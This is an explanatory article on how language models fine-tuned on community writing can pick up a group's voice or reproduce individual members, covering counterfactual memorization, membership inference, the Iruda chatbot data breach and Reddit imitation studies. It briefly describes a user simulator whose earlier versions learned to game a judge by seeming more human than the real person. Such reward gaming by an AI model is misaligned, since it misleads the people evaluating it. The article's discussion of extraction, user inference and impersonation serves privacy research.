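# Language models that imitate a community and models that reproduce its members

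## A group's way of writing and one person's words

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on a large body of writing, some of which comes from communities, such as forums, mailing lists, Reddit boards and company staff emailing one another. People in a community tend to share a vocabulary, a tone, favourite topics and jokes. A model trained on the group's posts can pick up this shared manner, called the community voice, well enough to write a new post that any member might have written. The same training may also lead the model to repeat a sentence that one member wrote.

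### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", a model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a simplified example in which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the step.

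Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a Shannon game, after the mathematician Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word and the other corrects every wrong guess. In a model, the correction is a small change to the weights, the numbers inside its network, that makes the right token more probable next time. A quantity called the loss measures how wrong the guess was. *Speech and Language Processing* has a chapter on this, *Large Language Models*, which gives the loss at each position as

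$$L = -\log p(\text{true next token}).$$

If the true next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53, and training adjusts the weights more. Training lowers the average loss over billions of tokens or more.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training after this first round, using a smaller, specific set of text, such as one forum's archive. A developer can adjust all the weights, or leave them fixed and train only a small added set, called an adapter.

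Training a model on a community's writing can shift its output recognisably towards the group's style. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a small IBM model on comments from Reddit boards about urban well-being. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell by 16–34% compared with the unmodified model, and the gap in emotional tone between generated and real replies shrank to between a third and a quarter of its former size.

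Fine-tuning can also cause a model to copy its training text. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) gave fine-tuned models the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 exactly. They excluded texts that the base model could already complete, because fine-tuning had not caused that copying. Their results suggest that the remaining copying in emails and chat logs comes largely from duplicated and templated text.

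The same training procedure can teach a model a group's habits and one person's sentences because the loss treats both as runs of tokens to predict. When a thousand posts use the same abbreviation, a weight change that captures it lowers the loss on all of them. When a sentence occurs once and follows no pattern, the only way to greatly lower its loss is to store something close to the sentence itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draw a similar contrast between spelling, which has regularities a model can learn, and birthdays, which have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model may therefore store a one-off detail or guess at it, so a convincing phone number in its output could belong to a real person or to nobody.

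### Four ways a person can show up

A model exposes a person most plainly when it outputs sentences that the person wrote. The South Korean chatbot Iruda did this when it answered with real people's messages. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting training text out of a model.

A match does not always prove memorization, though. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages. It correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages outside that data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was therefore predictable prose. Cooper and colleagues conclude that extraction claims need this kind of matched comparison, especially for short strings.

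Personal details are a separate problem, because a model can disclose a person's name, address or phone number even in a sentence that person never wrote. *Large Language Models* describes models trained on health records as a worse case.

A person's presence in the training data can also be detected even if the model never reproduces their writing. Someone who has a few samples of that writing can test whether the model fits them unusually well. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model fine-tuned only on writing by people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's writing was included reveals their diagnosis.

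Finally, a person's style may be recognisable in text that copies nothing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes versions of ChatGPT that researchers fine-tuned on the complete works of individual authors. In blind comparisons, readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the output to expert human imitations for stylistic fidelity, with an odds ratio of 8.16 (1 would mean no preference), although the text was not verbatim. Style can also identify people outside literature. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the strongest current models can name many human authors from one text, without web access or a list of candidates. Removing the username from a post may therefore not hide who wrote it, and having an AI paraphrase the text gives only partial protection, because clues in the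 content survive.

### The counterfactual test

As a workable test, a model is reproducing a person rather than writing in a group's voice if leaving that person's writing out of the training data would have made the output less likely. If the output would have been just as likely, it belongs to the group or to the language at large.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement for single texts. For a text x in a training set D, they define

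$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \overline{M}_{\text{with}}(x) - \overline{M}_{\text{without}}(x).$$

Each model trains on a random part of D. The first term is the average performance on x of the models that trained on x, and the second is the average for the models that did not. Zhang and colleagues measure performance as the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If the first group predicts 70% of the tokens correctly and the second 20%, the score is 0.5.

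Retraining a model for every text would be impractical, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Around 100 of the models had seen any given document and 300 had not, so they could score every document by comparing these two groups, using the same 400 models. Near-identical stock-market notices that a website had generated from a template scored about 0.036, a news story about one student's suspension scored 0.28, and an odd announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. Among documents with near-copies elsewhere in the data, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39).

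Extraction experiments find the reverse: repetition makes copying more likely. The two results are compatible because a much-repeated text is easy to extract from a model, but removing one copy changes little.

The same subtraction can measure how leaving out one training document changes a model's score on a different text, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. No single training document had more than a tiny influence on a typical test article. The researchers attribute this to patterns that many documents share, which is a fair description of how a model picks up a community's voice. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same counterfactual definition to fine-tuning, and differential privacy formalizes the same comparison.

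Training 400 copies of a large commercial model to settle such a question is impractical, so researchers use stand-ins for the second term. Borkar and colleagues use the base model before fine-tuning, and Cooper and colleagues use comparable passages that the model was not trained on.

### A forum of 1,000 members

An invented forum for home bakers has 1,000 members and 10,000 posts. Three hundred members have each called a failed loaf "one for the doorstop museum" once. Marta has written ten posts and ends all of them with "flour on the ceiling, peace in the house". Oskar has written 2,000 posts and opens every one with "Right then, bakers". Some other members have picked up his habit and open 400 of the remaining 8,000 posts the same way. For simplicity, the model in this example produces each phrase exactly as often as it occurs in the training posts.

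| Phrase | Trained on everyone | Trained without one person | Likelihood that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke | 300 of 10,000 posts (3.00%) | 299 of 9,990, without one joker who wrote ten posts (2.99%) | 99.8% |
| Marta's sign-off | 10 of 10,000 (0.10%) | 0 of 9,990, without Marta | 0% |
| Oskar's opening | 2,400 of 10,000 (24%) | 400 of 8,000, without Oskar (5%) | 21% |

The joke easily passes the test, because the model would still produce it if any one of the 300 members' writing were removed from the training data. The joke is therefore part of the community voice, even if one member coined it. The test depends on what is in the training data, not on who thought of the phrase first.

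Marta's sign-off fails the test completely. Although it appears in only one post in a thousand overall, anyone who types "flour on the ceiling" into the model is likely to get the rest back, and a model trained without Marta's posts would be unlikely to produce it. The test has to remove all ten of her posts together, because if the developers removed just one, nine copies would remain and the score for that post's sign-off would be close to zero.

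Oskar is the hard case. Without his posts, the model is about a fifth as likely to produce the opening, so read strictly, the test shows that it depends on him heavily. But a quarter of the forum's posts open that way, so his habits are part of how the group writes, and a model that didn't reproduce them would imitate the forum less accurately.

Kandpal and colleagues describe such a dataset as a weighted mixture of its users,

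$$\mathcal{D} = \sum_{u} \alpha_u \mathcal{D}_u,$$

where each user u has a typical way of writing, $\mathcal{D}_u$, and a share of the data, $\alpha_u$. Oskar's share is 0.2 and Marta's is 0.001. By their analysis a person is easier to detect when the share is large or when the writing is unlike everyone else's. Marta stands out by her phrasing, while Oskar has the larger share and some distinctive habits besides.

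No cutoff on the score settles Oskar's case, but removing him from the data helps. The opening persists in a weaker form because other members use it too, whereas a story that only he told would vanish. The opening is a matter of degree, while the story looks much more like Marta's sign-off.

The test can also miss disclosures of personal details. If another member once posted Marta's phone number, leaving out only Marta's own writing keeps the number in the data, and the model could disclose it just as readily. For personal details, the test should leave out everything written about the person as well as everything written by them.

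### Membership inference and AUROC

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. "Membership" here does not refer to belonging to a community. A tester usually starts from the probability that the model assigns to the text, since training raises it. Kandpal and colleagues point out that probability alone is misleading, because generic sentences score high even when the model did not train on them, and strange ones can score low even when it did. So testers often compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the text, which amounts to the counterfactual formula with one model on each side instead of hundreds.

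The usual summary of how well such a test works is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a tester scores eight posts. The four that the model trained on get 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the four it never saw get 7, 5, 4 and 2. With a cutoff of 6.5, the tester flags two of the four training posts, a true positive rate of 50%, and one of the four unseen posts, a false positive rate of 25%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff gives the curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen training post outscores a randomly chosen unseen one. The training post scores higher in twelve of the sixteen possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

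An average like this can hide the people who are worst off. If ten very unusual posts out of 1,000 training posts outscore every unseen post, and the other 990 are indistinguishable from unseen ones, the AUROC is 50.5%. That looks like guessing, although a tester could pick out those ten posts with no false alarms. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls this pattern, a small average effect with a large one in the tail, a "silent failure". Kandpal and colleagues accordingly also report the share of true cases that a test catches when it may raise false alarms on only a small fraction of the others, such as 1%.

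## Iruda, a chatbot that answered with real people's messages

Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that some English reports call Lee Luda, replied with messages that people had once typed to someone they knew, so finding real people's writing in it did not require a membership test. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. According to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021), it attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 amid complaints about its offensive remarks on sexual minorities. By then, Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, Iruda had also given out names, addresses and bank account numbers. These belonged to people who had used a different Scatter Lab product.

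### Two apps and a list of replies

That product was a dating advice app. Scatter Lab ran two such apps, Science of Love and Text At, which analysed the feelings in conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. Kim says that the dating app was downloaded 2.3 million times, and that Scatter Lab had promoted it as a source of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations for its AI technology.

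The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection regulator, later determined how Scatter Lab had used the messages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an English account of the decision, describes two uses. Scatter Lab trained an algorithm on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, an average of nearly 15,700 per user. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies. Iruda answered users by selecting one of those messages and sending it.

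Engineers call this a retrieval-based chatbot. In a typical one, a neural network turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, and does the same with every stored message. Training adjusts the network so that the two lists are similar when the message really did follow that conversation, and dissimilar when it did not. The similarity serves as a score s. For a conversation c and a database R, the reply is the stored message with the highest score:

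$$\text{reply} = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; s(c, r).$$

Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test again", and the chatbot scores four messages in its database as possible replies. "Again?? Haha, are you ok" scores 0.91, "I failed three times, don't worry" scores 0.88, "So when are you coming" scores 0.22, and "It's 14 Garden Street, second floor" scores 0.03. The chatbot sends the first one, which is a good answer. If another user asks "Where do you live?", the address scores highest, so the chatbot sends it.

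The system returns the address because it is working well. People asked where they live tend to reply with an address, so an algorithm that has learned from billions of real exchanges will rank messages with addresses near the top, and better training would make this more likely.

The design also explains why Iruda was so convincing as a student. A language model has to learn a community's voice from examples and can get it slightly wrong. Scatter Lab's system only had to learn which message fits which conversation, because its replies were texts that women in their twenties had sent, with the slang, spelling and jokes already in them.

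### Choosing a message and generating one

When a model generates a reply token by token, the probability of the whole reply, made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula gives some probability to almost any sentence, including sentences nobody has written. Copying is rare and happens when training has made one particular sequence very probable. A retrieval system gives zero probability to every sentence outside its database, so all of its output is copied.

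Repetition makes a generative model more likely to copy a message, but it matters much less in a retrieval system. The system scores each message by how well it fits the conversation, so it can choose a message that one woman sent once as easily as one that thousands of women sent. Deduplicating the database would still leave one copy of each message, which the system could retrieve.

Nor could Iruda invent a phone number, as a generative model can. If it sent one, somebody had typed it.

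Retrieval has one advantage for the people in the data, because Iruda will never send a message again once a developer deletes it from the database. Removing a person's influence from a trained model's weights generally requires retraining the model without their writing. Scatter Lab had people's messages in its database and their influence in a model's weights, since it had trained its selection algorithm on the 9.4 billion messages. But that algorithm produced scores rather than text, so the leaked sentences came directly from the database.

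If 40,000 women in the database had written "haha me too", that reply would pass the counterfactual test as easily as the bakers' joke, even though every copy came from somebody's private chat. The address on Garden Street fails, like Marta's sign-off. Iruda copied people's words every time it answered, but it exposed a recognisable person only when the words were distinctive.

A developer could turn this into a rule and keep only messages that, for example, at least 50 different people had sent in identical wording. That would remove nearly every address, account number and confession. It would also remove most long messages, because people rarely type the same long sentence, leaving the chatbot with replies like "haha", "me too" and "are you home yet". Staff could write the replies instead, which would protect everyone but take a lot of work. A generative model could write them with less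 work, but if it had trained on the same chats, somebody would have to check its sentences for copying.

### What the name filter missed

Scatter Lab apologised late on 13 January 2021. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the company admitted it had left internal test samples in code it published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company said the samples contained 100 chat sessions with roughly 1,700 sentences, and that its software had automatically removed real names but missed some.

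The regulator counted 1,431 messages, which had been on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021 alongside Scatter Lab's AI models. They contained 22 names without surnames and 34 place names, and revealed people's sex and whether the two people chatting were friends or lovers. The Future of Privacy Forum says that the place names excluded districts and neighbourhoods. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, and Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, a Korean lawyer's commentary on the decision, say that they were districts and neighbourhoods. Jo and Park are probably right. A first name, a neighbourhood and a relationship would often be enough for a friend to recognise someone.

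None of the 22 names included a surname, so Scatter Lab's filter may have looked for full names, which friends seldom use when they text each other. The company did not explain how the filter worked.

If the reply database had contained names at the same rate as the chat sessions, one in every 65 messages, it would have held about 1.5 million of them. This is only a rough indication, since 100 sessions are a small sample and nobody has shown that they resembled the database.

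The regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithm without doing anything to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the 9.4 billion messages. This finding was harsher than the company's account of its samples, but both could be true if the company filtered the test samples and not the training text. According to Park, finding every identifying detail in free text is practically impossible, so a company struggles to judge how thorough it has to be. Methods for removing such details have improved since, but they would have to be almost perfect for a chatbot that sends private messages to strangers.

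### Why "new service development" was not consent

The regulator opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. It ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), which Yonhap breaks down into a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million and an administrative fine of 47.8 million. This was South Korea's first sanction against a company for indiscriminate use of personal information in AI.

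Jo's report lists eight violations. Five concerned Text At and Science of Love:

- Scatter Lab had not informed users clearly and obtained their consent.
- It had collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent.
- It had processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent that the law requires.
- It had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.
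- It had neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of people who had been inactive for more than a year.

Two more violations concerned Iruda: Scatter Lab had collected children's data through the chatbot, and it had used the KakaoTalk messages for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. The last violation was the release on GitHub. Yonhap reports that Scatter Lab collected data from about 207,000 children across the three services, 39,000 of them through Iruda.

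The purpose violation matters most for anyone training a model on a group's messages. Both apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement to the policy. Read literally, that phrase covered Iruda, and in its January apology the company still maintained that there was "no legal issue" with consent.

The regulator held that the clause was too vague to count as consent. Someone who uploads a chat to find out whether a date went well cannot tell from it that the chat will help build a chatbot. According to Park, the regulator also reasoned that users could hardly have agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people. The decision covered Iruda's development as well as its operation, so using the messages for training was a violation even apart from showing them to strangers. Replacing the reply database with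 a generative model would have reduced the copying but not solved the consent problem.

Park explains that companies write such broad clauses because they collect text before they know what they will build with it, and going back to hundreds of thousands of people for fresh consent is hard. The broader the wording, the less users can foresee, and the weaker their consent becomes. Under the regulator's decision, a company has to ask again or find another legal ground. The decision was evidently difficult, as the commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that "even the experts did not agree".

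Better wording would not have helped the other people in the chats, because only one participant in a KakaoTalk conversation had to install the app. The others may never have heard of Scatter Lab, and Kim notes that the company did not get their consent. None of the eight violations in Jo's list deals with them specifically. If each of the 600,000 users had uploaded a chat with a different person who did not use the apps, the data would have covered 1.2 million people, half of whom had never accepted the apps' terms. Private chats are worse than public forums in this respect, because forum users at least post their own messages and accept the site's terms themselves.

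The penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, a 2023 amendment to South Korea's rules raised the cap on penalties from 3% of the revenue related to a violation to 3% of total revenue, excluding any revenue the company can show is unrelated. In August 2025 the regulator imposed a penalty of about 134.7 billion won on a telecommunications company that had leaked the data of more than 23 million users, or roughly 5,900 won per user.

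### The lawsuit

Users had started to organise a class action before the regulator reached a decision. Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*, reported that about 300 people were joining the case. They first asked a court to preserve the original KakaoTalk data and the database of 100 million replies. Scatter Lab planned to destroy the reply database and the model once the investigation ended, and the plaintiffs feared that they could not prove their losses afterwards. Their request conflicted with other users' demands that the company destroy all the KakaoTalk data. Destroying it was the surest way to stop further leaks, but would also have erased the evidence of whose messages the company had used.

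On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. The court also rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research.

Chambers explains that Korean law lets a company process pseudonymized information without consent if necessary for statistics, scientific research or keeping records in the public interest. Scatter Lab therefore had to show both that it had adequately disguised the people in the chats and that building Iruda counted as research. In 2021 Park had read the exception more broadly, as allowing companies to develop new services with pseudonymized data, and had suggested it as a possible option for companies with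 large stores of text. The ruling makes the exception look narrower than that, at least for a company whose data still contains identifying details.

The court awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won, or about $73 to $290. According to Chambers, South Korea's privacy act has no class action for damages, so people have to bring claims themselves, though several reports call this case a class action. If 300 plaintiffs each received the maximum, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, a little more than the regulator's penalty. Paying even the minimum to all 600,000 users would cost 60 billion won.

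Scatter Lab appealed, according to a July 2025 article, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). No news of a ruling on the appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

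## Models fine-tuned to sound like subreddits

Iruda could only repeat messages from its database. To generate new sentences in a group's voice, a developer can fine-tune a language model on the group's writing. Ghaffari and colleagues published RedditPersona, a set of programs that does this for subreddits, the topic boards that make up Reddit. They measured how well the resulting models imitate communities, but not whether the models copy individual members.

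### From comments to an adapter

Ghaffari and colleagues downloaded 152,761 posts and just over 16 million comments made in 112 subreddits from January 2022 to April 2026. They built a profile for each of the 301,429 people who had written at least ten comments across two or more of these subreddits. Each profile recorded where and when the person had posted, and a separate file held all of their text.

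The researchers then had to decide who belonged to which community. They tried five methods:

- by subreddit, assigning each person to the one where they were most active
- by shared subreddits, grouping people who post in the same places
- by writing, grouping people whose comments have similar content
- by a blend of shared subreddits and writing
- by replies, grouping people who answer one another

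Suppose a cyclist and a driver who hates cycle lanes both post mostly in their city's subreddit. Grouping users by where they post most puts the two in the same community. Grouping by writing might separate them, and grouping by replies might put them back together if they argue with each other often enough.

For each method, the researchers took the ten largest communities and trained one adapter for Granite 4.1-3B, an IBM model with about 3 billion weights. Each training example is a conversation that starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, which names the community. The next message contains the post, up to three comments from the thread and the comment that a member was answering. The last part is the member's real reply, which the model learns to produce word for word. After training, a user can switch between the communities' voices by changing the name in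 the system prompt.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a pooled adapter on all the communities' comments without dividing them up, and they tested the unmodified model.

### Measuring a group's voice

Ghaffari and colleagues used nine measures. Five cover vocabulary, variety of wording, topics and similarity of meaning to the real reply. The other four, perplexity, sentiment divergence, MAUVE and a community classifier, give the main results.

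Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over the N tokens of a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} L_t\right).$$

On comments held back from training, the unmodified model had a perplexity of 58, equivalent to choosing among 58 equally likely tokens at every step. The subreddit adapter lowered perplexity the most, to 38 (a 34% improvement), and the adapter for groups with similar writing lowered it the least, to 49 (16%).

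The pooled adapter reached 45 without learning about separate communities. If the test comments were about equally hard for each adapter, roughly two thirds of the subreddit adapter's improvement came from learning how people write in these subreddits generally, and a third from learning the particular community.

Sentiment divergence measures how much the distribution of sentiment in generated comments differs from that in real ones. Software rates each comment from very negative to very positive, and the divergence is zero if the two distributions of ratings are identical. It was 0.30 for the unmodified model and between 0.07 and 0.11 for the five community adapters. The pooled adapter scored 0.09, so most of this improvement also came from sounding like Reddit in general.

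MAUVE more broadly compares a collection of real texts with a collection of generated ones. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts these lists into clusters of similar texts. The score is high when the two collections are spread across the clusters in similar proportions, up to a maximum of 1.

Finally, a classifier tries to guess from the words in a generated comment which of the ten communities the model was imitating. Its F1 score combines precision P, the share of the comments it assigns to a community that belong there, and recall R, the share of that community's comments that it finds:

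$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Guessing would score about 0.1.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) | Community F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.0 | 0.025 | – |
| Pooled adapter | 45.1 | 0.239 | – |
| By subreddit | 38.3 | 0.079 | 0.262 |
| By shared subreddits | 40.6 | 0.105 | 0.239 |
| By blend | 42.6 | 0.157 | 0.224 |
| By replies | 43.5 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
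| By writing | 49.0 | 0.205 | 0.132 |

The five community adapters come in exactly opposite orders on the last two measures. The easier it is to tell which community an adapter is imitating, the less its output resembles real comments. (The pooled adapter's MAUVE score comes from a sample a tenth of the size, so it is not safe to compare with the others.)

Exaggeration could explain this trade-off, although Ghaffari and colleagues did not test the cause. The subreddit adapter also had the least varied wording of the five. If a model trained on the bakers' forum put the doorstop museum joke in 30% of its posts instead of 3%, a classifier would recognise the forum more easily, but its members would find the posts less convincing.

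The F1 of 0.262 is 2.6 times what guessing would achieve, but it is hard to tell whether that is good because Ghaffari and colleagues give no score for the classifier on real comments from the ten subreddits. If real comments are nearly as hard to tell apart, the adapter is doing well.

### Members' exact posts as target answers

An earlier Twitter experiment did include that comparison. For *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2025), Chu, He and colleagues collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and grouped users by who retweeted whom. They identified six communities, including one that promoted eating disorders and one that criticised it.

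They kept up to 10,000 tweets from each community, choosing the ones most predictable to a model of Twitter language. They used each tweet word for word as the target answer to one of 20 instructions, such as "What would you tweet?" They then fine-tuned a separate Llama-3 model for each community, mixing in 52,000 general examples so that the model could still follow other instructions.

The prompts in this method carry much less information than those in RedditPersona, where the thread gives the model some idea of what the reply will be about. Here, the same 20 instructions are paired with thousands of different tweets. Training on the data three times, as Chu and colleagues did, could therefore make the model more likely to memorize some of the tweets.

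To test the models, they generated tweets on 27 topics and compared them with tweets from an unmodified Llama-3 that had 250 of the community's real tweets in its prompt. They ran four tests:

- **Authenticity.** A classifier that could name the right community for 74% of real tweets had an F1 of 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's. An annotator who knew these communities preferred the fine-tuned version in 248 of 300 pairs. In a comparison of meaning, the fine-tuned tweets were closer to the real ones for five communities, but more than twice as far away for the one about weight-loss drugs.
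- **Emotional tone.** The mix of emotions was closer to the real one for most communities after fine-tuning.
- **Toxicity.** The spread of toxicity scores was also closer for most communities.
- **Harm.** Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders looked for harmful content, such as glorified dieting, in 360 tweets. The fine-tuned models matched the real mix of harms better.

The harm result is weak because the annotators agreed on a category of harm for only 41 tweets. These were split among three categories and three sources, so each combination had fewer than five tweets on average. The authenticity results are much stronger and suggest that fine-tuning a model captures a group's voice better than showing it examples.

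Matching a group's usual tone is easier than predicting its reaction to an event. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, gave two Gemini models news articles about COVID-19 and asked for a Reddit comment on each, with or without naming the subreddit that had discussed the article. Across 207 subreddits, naming the subreddit made the models much better at ranking communities from most negative to most positive, but it made little difference on individual articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time with the name and 59% without it, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse with the name. Wen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so an adapter might do better. But naming a subreddit in a prompt adds none of its members' writing to a model, so it creates no new risk of copying.

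### Imitating one person

Imitating an individual is harder, at least from a few samples. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts by one of 400 ordinary writers and a summary of what to write. A second program then judged whether the imitation and the person's real text had the same author. It matched them for about 96% of emails, 50–66% of Reddit posts and 17–21% of blog posts. The match rate for news articles was at least 95%, but it was 93–94% even when the models saw no samples, so the program was probably responding to the subject matter. Giving the models up to ten samples hardly helped.

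Jain, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate particular members of r/science, a subreddit about research, in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*. The model was given the thread and some of a person's earlier comments, and was asked to write the comment that the person had posted. In a second version it was also given the replies to the missing comment. It got the sentence type (statement or question) right about 91% of the time and formality about 74%, but it matched the strong emotions in a comment only about 60% of the time, with too little joy and too much anger. The paper was posted in August 2026 but used Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

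Training specifically for imitation works much better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, began by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on real replies. They then showed a larger model a person's history with two replies, one real and one generated, and had it rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it took the generated reply for the real one. The trained model's reward for a rating s was

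$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 removes any benefit from looking more human than the real person, which earlier versions had learned to do. People asked to pick the real reply in Reddit threads chose the generated one 50% of the time, compared with 41% after fine-tuning alone. The 50% figure partly reflects the limits of the human judges, who found Reddit threads hard to judge and were usually worse than a strong language model at spotting the real reply.

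The researchers held back two whole subreddits for testing, so the Reddit users this model imitated were not in its training data. The model imitated them using earlier comments in its prompt. By the counterfactual test, its training did not expose these users, since leaving their writing out would have changed nothing, but the model could still write convincing messages in their names. The researchers acknowledge that such a system is well suited to impersonation. Keeping a person's posts out of training data does not prevent impersonation if the posts are public.

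The details that make an imitation convincing may also identify the writer. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to paraphrase tweets in the style of 250 Twitter users, using each person's past tweets. Two other models compared the paraphrases with what the users had written and preferred the paraphrase 49.7% of the time on average, though the judges differed, with one preferring it in 57% of cases and the other in 43%. Arefin and Hammad then rewrote the past tweets in formal prose, without slang, personal details or cultural references. This preserved the meaning in 94.8% of cases, but the judges now preferred the paraphrase only 13% of the time.

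### Hashed usernames and unchanged sentences

RedditPersona's privacy steps leave people's writing style in place. Its optional anonymization stage deletes web links and any personal names that language software recognises, and it replaces each username with a hash, a code computed from the name and a secret value. Without the secret value, anyone could hash a list of Reddit usernames and look for matches.

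This is pseudonymization, because the rest of each comment is unchanged. Ghaffari and colleagues describe no step for phone numbers, email addresses or street addresses. Software that looks for names can also miss some, as Scatter Lab found. Because the comments are public, searching for a distinctive sentence could lead to the original post and its author.

A hash also links a person's comments, because the same username always produces the same code. Researchers need that link to study individuals over time. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,862 real users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, with names replaced by randomized codes and about 950 recorded actions per user. A record that long contains many clues to a person's identity, even without a name.

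Chu and colleagues had more sensitive material. They note that some of the tweets disclose diagnoses and body weight, and that many of the writers assumed they were anonymous. They deleted links, hashtags and mentions of other users, and say they anonymized the posts before training. They also argue that studying a community as a whole avoids the ethical problems of diagnosing individuals without their consent. For example, they had each fine-tuned model answer a screening questionnaire for eating disorders, and the answers describe the group. This argument is a reasonable defence of the questionnaire, but it covers the model only if the model does not repeat what individual members wrote.

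### High scores from copied text

A model can score well at imitation by copying its samples. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six recent models reviews by 100 Amazon customers with consistent styles and asked for imitations. They measured the distance between texts with a model trained to recognise authors. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people were 0.37 apart, and an imitation within about 0.26 of the original counted as a success. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves. Most of the other models copied less and did not get close to the target styles.

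A fine-tuned model can copy training text from its weights, with the same effect as Gemini's copying from its prompt. Jones, Nurse and Li (*Are You Robert or RoBERTa?*, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 50 to 250 posts by one person at a time. They tested whether programs that identify authors would attribute its output to that person. Removing generated posts that were too similar to the training posts made little difference for bloggers. For Twitter users it reduced the attribution score, substantially with one of the programs, so some of the apparent imitation there was repeated text.

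A good score on RedditPersona's nine measures does not show whether a model exposes members, because none of the measures would detect copied comments. Suppose a program ignored the conversation and posted a random training comment from the named subreddit. Its comments would match the real ones almost perfectly in sentiment, topics and vocabulary, and its MAUVE score would be close to the maximum. The classifier would recognise the community as easily as it does from real comments. The program would score badly only on similarity to the reply the member wrote. It would be a cruder version of Iruda, exposing somebody's words with every comment.

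Perplexity is harder to fake in this way because Ghaffari and colleagues calculated it on comments held back from training. But they do not say whether they kept all of each person's comments in the same set. If Oskar's posts are in both the training and held-out sets, a model can lower its perplexity by learning his habits, and the improvement will look like a better grasp of the forum.

The researchers could test for copying without much difficulty by searching the generated comments for long runs of words from the training comments, using the kind of matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend.

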